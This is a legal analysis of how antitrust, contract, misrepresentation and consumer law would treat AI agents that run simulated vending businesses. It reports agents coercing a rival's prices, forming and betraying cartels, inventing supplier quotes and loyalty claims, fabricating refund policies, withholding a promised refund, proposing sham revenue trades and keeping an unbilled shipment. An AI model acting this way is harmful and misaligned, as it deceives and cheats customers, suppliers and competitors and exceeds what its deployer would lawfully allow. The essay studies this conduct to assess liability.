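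A low maximum could still drive the rival out of business by leaving it only 10 cents a bottle. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that a telephone company had squeezed them this way by charging high wholesale prices and low retail prices. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the company had no antitrust duty to supply them and the providers had not shown that its retail prices were predatory. Vendings and Stuff has no duty to supply its rival either, and $1.80 is more than the $1.50 it pays.

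California law is stricter than federal law. In *Mailand v. Burckle* (1978), the state's Supreme Court treated an agreement on resale prices as illegal per se under the Cartwright Act. The court has not reconsidered that rule since *Leegin*, but the state's attorney general later brought cases over minimum resale prices against two cosmetics companies, DermaQuest and Bioelements, and both settled. A California appeals court held in *Kolling v. Dow Jones* (1982) that a supplier forms an unlawful combination if it coerces distributors into following its prices. A rival in San Francisco that gave in to a minimum price would therefore probably have a better claim under state law, because it would not have to prove the agent's motive or the company's market share.

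### A supplier that competes with its customer

Vendings and Stuff both supplies the rival and competes with it, and the federal claim would be much stronger if a court treated their agreement as horizontal. Setting either a minimum or a maximum price would then be illegal per se. The Supreme Court applied the per se rule to maximum prices in *Maricopa County*, where doctors had agreed on maximum fees.

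The plaintiff's best precedent is *United States v. McKesson & Robbins* (1956). McKesson made its own line of drugs and was also the largest drug wholesaler in the country. It agreed on minimum resale prices with independent wholesalers that competed with its own wholesale branches. At the time, federal law exempted many resale price agreements from the antitrust laws, but not agreements between competitors. The Supreme Court held that McKesson's agreements fell outside the exemption and were illegal per se, even though McKesson was also the wholesalers' supplier. The decision has lost some of its force because every resale price agreement without an exemption was then illegal per se, which is no longer the rule.

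Modern courts have mostly applied the rule of reason instead when a supplier also competes with its retailers. When *Leegin* returned to the lower courts, the shop argued that because Leegin had its own stores, it was fixing prices with competing retailers. The Fifth Circuit rejected this in 2010 and applied the rule of reason. The Ninth Circuit had already preferred that test for suppliers with their own outlets in *Krehl v. Baskin-Robbins* (1982). The argument for this approach is that manufacturers often sell both directly and through shops, and a supplier normally gains nothing by making its retailers inefficient.

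The same uncertainty protects defendants in criminal cases. In *United States v. Brewbaker* (2023), a drainage-structure manufacturer bid for public contracts in North Carolina against its own distributor. An executive of the manufacturer obtained the distributor's prices and made sure his company bid higher. A jury convicted him, but the Fourth Circuit reversed the Sherman Act conviction. It held that the indictment described a relationship that was both horizontal and vertical, so the per se rule did not automatically apply.

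There are good reasons to treat the Arena case differently. Leegin designed the belts it sold and had a brand to protect. Vendings and Stuff resells drinks that other companies make and advertise, and the rival could sell the same brands without it. The two companies were also competitors before either supplied the other. If the record showed that the agent began wholesaling to control a competitor, as Fable 5 planned, the supply arrangement would be a means of restraining competition and the minimum price would serve no other purpose.

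In that case a court should apply the per se rule, although *Krehl* makes the result uncertain. The agent's motive is not formally part of the test, but it would matter in practice because judges consider a restraint's purpose when they classify it.

### California's ban on coercion

One of the two prohibitions in California's AB 325 applies only to conspiracies, but the other requires neither an agreement nor a dominant company. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* summarises the second as a ban on coercing others to adopt an algorithm's pricing recommendations. A threat to stop supplies is an obvious form of coercion, but the ban covers only a pricing algorithm that at least two people use and that relies on competitors' data.

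Vendings and Stuff's agent probably meets the condition about data if it looks at its rivals' prices. According to SCOCAblog, an algorithm that uses only its owner's data is outside the law. The condition about users is harder to meet. Both machines in the Mythos Preview test ran on Claude models, but different versions. The rival could argue that the two companies have shared an algorithm since the agent began setting both prices. A court might call this argument circular, because the coercion itself would create the shared use that the ban requires.

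It is also unclear whether the ban covers a threat that fails, because the rival would not have adopted the price. The plaintiff would have to prove pressure, but the wording does not require a particular reason for it. A deployer could hardly argue that its agent threatened the rival by accident, whatever the threat was meant to achieve.

### Economic dependence in Germany and France

German law covers suppliers that have power over a particular customer without dominating a market. Under section 20 of the German competition act, a company may not unfairly obstruct a business that depends on it and has no sufficient and reasonable alternative. In the *Rossignol* case (1975), the Federal Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the rule to a ski manufacturer that had refused to supply a sports shop. Rossignol did not dominate the market for skis, but customers expected a good sports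 shop to stock the brand.

A vending operator could depend on a supplier in this way if no other supplier could provide the drinks its customers demanded. The Arena rival would probably lose, because it could buy the same drinks from the wholesalers that served everyone else. The act also forbids a company with superior market power from charging small competitors more for goods than it charges its own retail customers, unless it has an objective justification. With a wholesale price of $1.70 and a retail price of $1.80, Vendings and Stuff would narrowly comply. Neither provision requires the plaintiff to prove a hostile motive, though a court could consider one when it weighs both sides' interests.

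Section 21 of the same act fits the agents' conduct better. It forbids companies to threaten others with disadvantages, or promise them advantages, to induce conduct that competition law does not let them agree on. This could cover Mythos Preview's threat and Opus 5's discount even if the other side refused. The section applies even if the company is not dominant and the other side does not depend on it. A plaintiff must show what the threat was meant to achieve, but an email with the words "charge $2.15 or I will stop supplying you" is enough to show this. The section might not cover a threat meant to impose a maximum price, because suppliers are usually allowed to agree on maximum prices with their retailers.

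France also prohibits the abuse of economic dependence if it could affect the functioning or structure of competition. In 2020 its competition authority fined Apple €1.1 billion, partly for its treatment of independent shops that specialised in Apple products. These shops complained of shortages while Apple's own stores had stock. An appeals court cut the fine to about €372 million in 2022 but upheld the finding on dependence. The shops had built their whole business around Apple, so they depended on it much more than a business that needs cola depends on its supplier.

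French law offers the Arena rival two simpler claims. A company that abruptly ends an established commercial relationship without enough written notice owes damages, even if it had no bad motive and the customer does not depend on it. Imposing a minimum resale price is also a criminal offence, with a basic fine of €15,000, but this would again raise the problem of finding intent in a company whose staff knew nothing.

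### Minimum resale prices in the EU and the UK

EU law treats minimum resale prices much more severely than *Leegin* does. The European Commission exempts many agreements between suppliers and retailers from Article 101, but not if they fix a minimum price. A supplier may set a maximum price or recommend one, as long as it doesn't use threats or rewards to make that price a minimum. The dispute over suppliers that compete with their customers therefore matters less in the EU, since an agreement that fixes a minimum price loses the exemption whether or not the supplier competes with the retailer.

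In *Super Bock* (2023), a Portuguese brewer gave its distributors minimum resale prices and monitored whether they complied. Those that did not risked losing discounts and supplies. The Court of Justice held that a supplier and its distributors can have an agreement even if the distributors accept the prices only tacitly, but that an authority must examine the economic and legal context before it concludes that such an agreement is harmful by nature. An American court applying *Monsanto* would require more than tacit acceptance to find an agreement.

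A very small company could use that condition in its defence. For machines on a single street, national law would usually apply instead of Article 101. UK law has similar rules on minimum resale prices, and in 2020 the CMA fined the guitar maker Fender £4.5 million for restricting online discounts. Neither EU nor UK law requires the authority to prove the agent's motive to establish an infringement, but the authority can impose a fine only for intentional or negligent conduct.

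If the rival refuses the demand and loses its supplies, there is no agreement on prices, so Article 101 is of little help to it. The UK has no general rule on economic dependence that the rival could rely on instead.

### The supply contract

Contract law applies regardless of a company's market share. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, requires the parties to every contract to act in good faith. This means being honest and observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. The duty covers only how they perform and enforce an existing contract. If the rival bought each delivery separately, Vendings and Stuff could decline the next order for almost any reason.

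If the companies had an ongoing contract with no end date, either could normally end it by giving reasonable notice. How much notice is reasonable depends largely on how long the customer needs to find another supplier, which for canned drinks may be a few days. Suppose the rival usually sells 100 drinks a day at $2.15 and pays $1.70 for each. If an immediate cut-off empties its machine for five days, it loses $225 in profit. A court would not ask why the agent had ended the contract, but few people would sue for that amount.

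The rival is in a stronger position if it has a fixed contract. Suppose Vendings and Stuff has promised to deliver 1,000 bottles at $1.70, and its agent threatens to withhold them unless the rival raises its retail price. A definite threat to break a contract is a breach, known as repudiation, so the rival can buy the bottles elsewhere and claim the extra cost. If the threat is ambiguous, the rival can demand written assurance that the bottles will be delivered, and treat the contract as broken if none arrives within a reasonable time of no more than 30 days.

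The rival might give in instead. In *Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel* (1983), a steel producer threatened to stop deliveries unless its customers paid more than the contract price. They could not find enough steel elsewhere, so they agreed. The Sixth Circuit held that the producer could not enforce the change, because a threat to break a contract suggests bad faith and the producer had not shown otherwise. The court asked whether a real commercial difficulty had motivated the demand, so the agent's written reasoning could matter more here than in most antitrust claims. If that reasoning records a plan to control a competitor and mentions no cost problem, the company would struggle to show good faith.

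### Economic duress

A party can cancel an agreement made under economic duress. The leading American example is *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971). Loral was building radar sets for the US Navy and bought parts from Austin. Austin stopped deliveries and demanded higher prices and a second contract. Loral asked ten other suppliers, but none could deliver in time. Loral accepted Austin's terms, received the parts and then sued. New York's highest court let Loral recover the price increase, because Austin had threatened to break its existing contract and Loral had no practical alternative.

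The Arena rival would have trouble with the last point because it could order from the shared wholesalers. Its case would be stronger if its machine were nearly empty, its cash had run out and another supplier needed a week to deliver. It would also have to object soon after the danger had passed. Even then, cancelling its promise would free it to set its own prices but would not automatically compensate it for lost customers.

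Duress is harder to establish if the company only threatened something it had a right to do. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, such a threat can still be improper if the resulting bargain is unfair and carrying out the threat would hurt the victim without significantly benefiting the threatening party. The rival might argue that the agent's only aim was to make the rival poorer. The company would answer that cutting off a competitor brings in customers, which is a significant benefit.

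English courts are stricter still about what counts as duress. In *Pakistan International Airline v Times Travel* (2021), a small travel agency in Birmingham earned most of its income from selling one airline's tickets. The airline cut the agency's allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and offered to restore it if the agency gave up its claims for unpaid commission. The agency agreed and later sued. The UK Supreme Court found no duress, because the airline had acted lawfully and had genuinely believed that it did not owe the commission. The judges did not want to make duress a general remedy for unequal bargaining power.

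The company's state of mind can therefore decide an English case. A court might examine the AI agent's reasoning to see whether the agent knew its demand was unjustified, but it would first have to attribute that knowledge to the company that deployed the agent. If the agent had demanded a minimum price, the rival could avoid arguing about knowledge, because an English court would not enforce a promise that broke competition law.

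## AI agents that make contracts, mislead suppliers and withhold refunds

An AI agent that runs a shop mostly handles ordinary contracts. It orders stock, negotiates prices and answers complaints, and usually nobody at the company reads its messages before they are sent. Two court decisions show how judges have treated simpler software that made a costly bargain or gave a customer wrong information.

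### Trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main trader. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing its own orders. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay what they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, for them at the best price available. The seller was a company called B2C2, whose trading program had offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

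Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. If that side should have known but did not, a court can cancel the contract only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

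Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the court examined the thinking of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, a director who had set the price of 10 bitcoin. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running when it had no market data and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, so the trades stood. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

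What people learned later could also matter, up to the moment of each trade. If Boonen had noticed that the exchange was failing and left the program running to profit from it, the court would have taken that into account.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He reasoned that any human trader who saw these trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 noticed the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, because it could easily correct the error and no third party's interests prevented it.

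### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this policy correctly.

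In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares.

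Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in an email to fellow academics headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the case low-level and only superficially analysed. The airline had not explained what kind of chatbot it used. Sookman (2024), in a commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from older cases on pre-programmed tools. The result still seems right, because a company that uses software to answer customers' questions has little reason to complain when they believe the answers.

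### Whose knowledge counts when software chooses its own words

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the court could treat Boonen as having decided each trade in advance. An AI agent running on a language model may give different answers to the same email, and nobody has written those answers beforehand.

Suppose a misplaced decimal point in a supplier's price list offers bottles at 15 cents instead of $1.50. The AI agent of Vendings and Stuff writes in its reasoning that this must be a typing error, then orders 2,000 bottles before anyone corrects it. The supplier stands to lose $2,700. A court applying the *Quoine* test would ask what the programmer knew. The programmer could be Anthropic, which trained the model but has never heard of the supplier, or the manager of Vendings and Stuff, who wrote the prompt without thinking about pricing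 errors. On a strict reading, neither knew of the mistake, so the company could keep its bargain even though its own records show that the agent had identified the error.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls this the "Knowledge Issue" and asks whose mental state should count when no human took part. A court could treat the agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge, but it would then have to decide whether software can know things. Mance's approach avoids that problem because a judge need only ask what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the order. But the majority stressed that companies that trade by software want to know that a completed trade is final, and this approach makes that less certain.

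American law is already closer to Mance's view. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party that made a serious mistake about a basic assumption can usually cancel the contract if the other side had reason to know of it. Any buyer would have reason to know that 15 cents is a mistake for a bottle that normally costs $1.50. California law goes further, as *Donovan v. RRL Corporation* (2001) shows. A newspaper mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995, about $12,000 too little. The state's Supreme Court let the dealer cancel the contract even though the buyer had not known of the mistake, because enforcing it would have been unconscionable. A supplier in San Francisco would therefore have a good chance of cancelling the order without proving what anyone knew.

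### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, a company cannot escape a contract by arguing that no human agreed to it. The section provides that the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person's review. The drafters' comments anticipated software that could learn from experience, and suggested that courts interpret the definition to cover it.

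The Act also makes attribution easier. It attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and according to the drafters' comments, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. An order emailed by the AI agent of Vendings and Stuff is therefore the company's order. Antitrust law has no such provision, which is one reason it is easier to hold the company to a purchase of 2,000 bottles than to prove that it took part in a cartel.

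The Act lets a human customer who types 100 instead of 10 into an automated shop cancel the order if the shop gave no chance to correct the mistake and the customer acts promptly. It does not protect companies from their own software's errors. If a company's AI agent orders 10,000 cans instead of 1,000, the company must take them or pay damages, unless the supplier had reason to know that the order was wrong.

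The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024, which countries can enact or adapt. Under it, a contract is likewise not invalid merely because no person reviewed it, and an automated system's actions are attributed to the party that uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. However, the other party may not rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the system's user could not reasonably have expected that action. This rule would help Vendings and Stuff if its agent suddenly offered a supplier $100 a can, but not if the agent offered an inflated but believable price. The protection also becomes weaker as companies learn what their agents tend to do.

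Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that consumers whose own AI agents book the wrong hotel or order the wrong bag will try to recover the money by returning the purchase or asking their card company to reverse the payment (a chargeback). Shops may allow this, but a US buyer generally has no legal right to return goods merely because the software chose badly. British and European consumers have 14 days to cancel most online purchases of goods, but not hotel bookings for particular dates.

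### What the agents told their suppliers

The agents in Andon Labs' simulations won some contracts by lying. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer "ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you". In fact, it had also bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order. The supplier cut its price by 40 per cent. Opus 4.6 also claimed to have quotes of 50 to 80 cents a unit for crisps, but the simulation's records contain no such quotes.

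Other models also made up quotes. Fable 5 told a supplier that a competing distributor was charging less, and TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 fabricated competitors' quotes when negotiating. This behavior is not inevitable, since Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8. The supplier in the simulation is also software, so the results don't show whether an experienced wholesaler would have believed the agents.

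Proving that such a statement was false should be fairly easy. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a language model lists the verifiable claims in each agent's emails, such as prices, stock or past actions, and the researchers compare them with the simulator's records. Claims about cash were harder to check because an agent's balance changes during the day, so comparing them with a single recorded figure made many honest statements look false. A supplier's lawyer could similarly compare an agent's claims with the company's order history, taking care to establish what was true when the agent sent the email.

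In law, a misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that persuades someone to make a contract, so not every false impression counts. Judges rarely take bargaining talk such as "I can't pay more than a dollar" seriously, but a false claim about a rival offer is different. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), a landlord more than doubled a tenant's rent after falsely saying that someone else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the tenant to sue. An invented offer from another supplier puts the same kind of pressure on a seller.

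The loyalty claim is weaker in one respect, because the supplier could check how many units the agent had bought from it. The supplier could not check whether the agent also bought elsewhere, so its case would depend on the word "exclusively".

### Remedies that need no proof of a lie

Lawyers classify misrepresentations by the speaker's state of mind. A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false or does not care whether it is true, negligent if the speaker believes it without good reason, and innocent if the speaker believes it with good reason. The supplier's remedies depend on which kind it can prove.

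| Misrepresentation | What the supplier must show about the company's state of mind | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | Nothing | Cancel the contract |
| Negligent | In California, no reasonable ground for believing the statement. In England, the company must prove that it had one | Cancel, or damages |
| Fraudulent | Knowledge that the statement was false, or indifference to whether it was true | Cancel, or damages, and in California possibly punitive damages |

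Cancelling the contract is the simplest option. Under the *Restatement*, a party can cancel if a material misrepresentation led it to agree and it was justified in relying on the statement, even if no one meant to deceive it. Suppose the supplier normally charges $1.50 a bottle, but the agent's false statement gets the company 500 bottles at 90 cents each. If the company has already sold the drinks, it cannot return them, so a court would normally make it pay what they were worth. If they were worth $1.50 each, the supplier recovers another $300. If other customers were paying 90 cents, it recovers nothing more.

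A claim for negligence is well suited to false statements made by AI agents. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a company whose false statement led to a contract owes damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. In *Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), a company that hired out barges overstated how much they could carry. Its manager had relied on a figure in Lloyd's Register, usually an authoritative source. The company still lost, because the correct figure was in documents at its office.

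Vendings and Stuff would be in a worse position than the barge company. Its manager never read the email, so nobody at the company believed the quotes were real. The company's order history would also contradict the claim of exclusivity. California's Civil Code also treats a false statement made without reasonable grounds as a form of deceit, though there the supplier has to prove the lack of grounds. A company that leaves negotiation to an unsupervised agent therefore gives up the best defence to a negligence claim.

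### When the supplier alleges fraud

Fraud is harder to prove because someone must have been dishonest. English courts are reluctant to find dishonesty by combining what one innocent person knew with what another said. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent gave the buyer of a bungalow a false impression of it, not knowing that it had serious structural problems. The owner knew about the problems but not what the agent would say. The Court of Appeal found no fraud because neither had been dishonest. The manager of Vendings and Stuff, who knew nothing about the quotes, looks more innocent than the bungalow's owner.

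The supplier would argue that the agent's reasoning meets the dishonesty requirement for fraud. A court would then have to attribute the software's knowledge to the company, which is also what makes price-fixing prosecutions difficult. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) expect prosecutors to struggle when an AI agent commits the misconduct, and think prosecutors may turn to civil statutes instead. The problem matters less to the supplier, which can recover most of its loss without alleging fraud.

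The supplier might still sue for fraud in order to seek punitive damages. California allows them for fraud, but a company pays them only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the fraud, or knowingly employed someone unfit. A managing agent is an employee with real power over company policy. An AI agent that runs the entire business has such power, but it is not an employee. However, if the manager reads in a weekly report that the agent is inventing quotes and lets it continue, the supplier could argue that a human approved the fraud.

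A contract can be dishonest even when neither party is misled. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a coffee market in which AI agents run competing roasters. In one test, each roaster's board judged the business only on revenue, with a target of $20,000. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Each could then record $30,000 of revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ran the other roaster, refused because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". When a second GPT-6 Astra ran the other roaster, it agreed to such a trade in every run.

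Neither roaster could claim misrepresentation, because both understood the deal. The victims would be investors or lenders who relied on the accounts, and their claims would again depend on whether they had to prove intent. Here the company set the target that made the trade attractive, so a plaintiff could point to at least one human decision.

### A false quote as an antitrust violation

Lying to a supplier can also break a little-used part of US antitrust law. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts sellers' ability to charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods if this may harm competition. Section 2(f) makes a buyer liable for knowingly inducing a price that breaks this rule. The seller has a defence if it cut the price in good faith to match a competitor's offer, and the buyer can often rely on that defence too.

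A buyer that invents a competitor's offer to get a lower price may be liable even if the seller has a good defence. In *Kroger v. FTC* (1971), a supermarket chain misled a dairy about rival bids and obtained a lower price for milk. A federal appeals court held the chain liable even though the dairy, which believed the story, had a good defence. In *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. FTC* (1979), the Supreme Court cleared a buyer that had not lied, but did not decide whether a buyer that lied would be liable.

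The agents in the Arena share suppliers, so if one wins a discount with a false quote, a rival could end up paying 60 cents more for the same bottle. The rival could lose most of its sales as a result, and could sue for three times its loss. It would have to show that at least one of the supplier's sales crossed a state line and that the price difference lasted long enough to threaten competition. Opus 4.6's single further order probably would not be enough. The rival would also have to show that the discount was obtained "knowingly", which again raises the question of whose knowledge counts. The supplier can avoid that question by suing to cancel the contract, but the rival cannot.

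### The Harvard experiments

The broadest study of such conduct comes from Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who worked with Andon Labs. They had 20 commercially available models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, each run a simulated vending business for a year (Harvard Gazette, *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 2026). The set-up resembled Vending-Bench 2, with a small opening stock of crisps and soft drinks. Soltes and Jung told the agents to maximise profit and gave them no instructions about breaking rules.

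In some experiments an agent worked alone. In others, four agents competed, as in the Arena, and three of them formed a cartel they called the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

The agents' handling of refunds is the most interesting part for contract law. Some agents told customers that a defect was a normal variation in the product, and others invented company policies to avoid taking goods back. Soltes and Jung charged the agents for the text they processed, on top of a daily fee, so thinking about a complaint cost money. At first the agents weighed each request carefully, but later they dismissed most of them, often without reading them properly. Soltes compares this to the shortcuts people take under similar pressure.

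Soltes concludes that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it to make more money. The reasoning logs support this for the invented policies. An agent that stops reading complaints to save money is harder to call dishonest, since it may not know which customers have a good claim. Real deployers also pay for the text their agents process, so the same incentive exists outside the simulation. They could remove much of this incentive by having ordinary software refund small claims automatically. Refunding a $3.50 snack may well cost less than having a model process the complaint.

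### Customers who never got their money

In the simulation, a customer named Bonnie complained to Opus 4.6 about an expired Snickers bar. Claude World reports that the agent promised her a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it, reasoning that "every dollar counts". At the end of the year, the agent listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

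A real customer would not have to prove any of this reasoning. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a shop that sells food promises that the food is fit to eat and of ordinary quality, unless the shop has validly excluded that promise. If the expired bar did not meet that standard, the company broke the contract when the machine dispensed the bar, and the customer could claim her money back whether or not the agent had promised a refund.

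The exact wording of the agent's reply would matter only if the customer alleged fraud. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* says that the agent lied to her about having processed a refund, which is a false statement about the past. A promise to pay is fraudulent only if the speaker did not intend to keep it when making it, so an agent that promised in good faith and changed its mind an hour later only broke its promise. Its reasoning log might show whether it made the promise before or after deciding not to pay.

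Few customers would sue over a $3.50 refund, so consumer law relies on public authorities and group claims. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices without proof of intent. Customers can recover what they paid, and public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. If an agent ignored a hundred valid claims for $3.50, the company would save $350 and face a maximum penalty of $250,000. A judge setting the amount would consider whether the company acted wilfully, and an entry in its own records listing refund avoidance as a strategy would count against it. An agent that invents a policy against refunds may also break the state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which forbids companies from misstating a customer's rights.

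The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive practices, and it too does not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. When it announced a group of AI cases in September 2024, its chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" (quoted in McDermott Will & Emery's *AI and the Law*). Most of those cases concerned companies that had used or sold AI deceptively, not agents that had become deceptive on their own, but the legal test depends on the effect on customers.

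British customers have clearer rights. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a shop must pay a refund within 14 days of agreeing that it is due, so Opus 4.6's reply to Bonnie would have started that period. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. Its March 2026 guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with consumers starts from the position that consumer law applies to an agent's actions as it does to those of staff, so a company could not defend itself by saying that its agent had decided complaints cost too much to read.

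Paying refunds honestly would not have cost Opus 5 much. TechRepublic reports that it refunded $8.54 across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, under 2 per cent of the roughly $7,400 it made.

Soltes suggests that the most straightforward answer is to hold the managers who oversee the software responsible, but notes that the software saves much less if a person must check every decision. Kolt (2026), writing about AI agents and the law of agency, doubts that monitoring will work well on systems that make decisions at great speed and scale and in ways nobody can interpret. The company owes refunds whether or not a manager is at fault, and can decide for itself whether supervision costs less than the claims.

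### Why a betrayed cartel member cannot sue

The agents also broke promises to one another. TechRepublic counts 11 truces that Opus 5 broke across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Where a truce was an agreement on prices, the victim would have no claim for breach of contract. EU and UK law make such agreements automatically void, and the US Supreme Court said in *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982) that courts may not enforce a promise that violates the antitrust laws. If courts enforced these agreements, a judge would have to order a company to keep its prices up, or to compensate a rival after lowering them. Letting cartel members cheat without liability to one another also makes cartels less stable, which benefits customers.

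Suing under antitrust law would not work either. Under *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), a plaintiff must have lost money because of whatever made the conduct illegal. The betrayed company lost sales because its rival charged less, which is competition. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Courage v Crehan* (2001) that a party to an unlawful agreement can sometimes claim damages, but national law may bar the claim if that party bears significant responsibility for the agreement. Such a rule would exclude most companies whose agents had willingly joined a cartel.

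If one agent pays another $200 to stop selling water, and the other takes the money but keeps selling, an American court would probably refuse to help either company. An English court might order repayment. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), a man had handed over £620,000 for a bet based on inside information that never arrived, and the UK Supreme Court let him recover it. The repayment returned him to his original position without giving him the profit he had hoped for.

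Cartel members can still make enforceable contracts about other things. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because the sale was part of a plan to prop up the price. The Supreme Court made him pay, since he had received onions at a fair price and the sale made sense on its own. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 sold stock to GPT-5.2, which had run out, at markups of 22 to 75 per cent. Both belonged to the February cartel, but GPT-5.2's deployer would still have to pay for the stock.

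## An AI agent that keeps a shipment it was not billed for

Besides threatening its rival, Claude Mythos Preview kept a duplicate shipment that it knew the supplier had not billed for. Anthropic does not report whether the agent sold the goods.

Keeping someone else's goods violates their property rights but is not in itself anticompetitive. The supplier does not compete with the agent, the two have made no agreement about prices, and an agent that did not pay for its stock may charge its customers less. The supplier would therefore have to rely on sales law, conversion or restitution, and a prosecutor might consider a theft charge.

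Suppose Vendings and Stuff's AI agent orders 200 bottles at $1.50 each. The supplier's warehouse packs the order twice and delivers 400, but the invoice covers only 200. The agent pays the $300, notes in its reasoning that the supplier seems unaware of the mistake, and sells all 400 bottles at $2.50 each. The extra 200 bottles, which would have cost another $300, brought in $500.

### What a buyer may do with too many bottles

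Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer that receives more than it ordered may reject everything, accept everything, or keep the amount it ordered and reject the rest. In *Mitral Corp. v. Vermont Knives, Inc* (1989), a knife maker had agreed to buy 7,800 blade blanks, but the seller sent 10,985. The knife maker refused the second shipment, then collected it after the seller's lawyer complained that storage fees were mounting. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that the knife maker had not accepted the 3,185 extra blanks, because it had rejected them in time and was holding them at the seller's request.

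Vendings and Stuff could have protected itself with one email reporting the 200 extra bottles, and would not have had to send them back. In *J. A. Ruhl Clothing Co. v. Singleton*, a 1912 Missouri case, the court said that a buyer who wants to undo a contract after receiving the wrong quantity can offer to return the goods or notify the seller. The shopkeepers in that case had instead put their own marks on clothes they knew they had not ordered, and sold nearly all of them.

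Selling surplus goods normally counts as accepting them. Under the Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code's *What constitutes acceptance of goods*, which has the standard wording, a buyer accepts goods by doing "any act inconsistent with the seller's ownership". A note to the section cites a case in which the court thought a buyer might have accepted a farmer's grain just by mixing it with other farmers' grain. A buyer also accepts goods by failing to reject them after a reasonable chance to inspect them.

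A buyer must pay the contract rate for goods it accepts, a rule that New York courts take directly from the Code. Vendings and Stuff therefore owes another $300. The missing invoice does not cancel the debt, because an invoice is only a request for money the buyer already owes.

The buyer owes the same amount under English law. Section 30 of the Irish Statute Book's *Sale of Goods Act, 1893* requires a buyer that accepts an excess delivery to pay for all of it at the contract rate, and the UK's current Act of 1979 keeps this rule. Judges had already explained the reasoning in *Cunliffe v Harrison* (1851), where a wine merchant delivered fifteen hogsheads of claret against an order for ten. Baron Parke described the delivery of more than ten as a proposal for a new contract. A buyer accepts that proposal by drinking or selling the extra wine.

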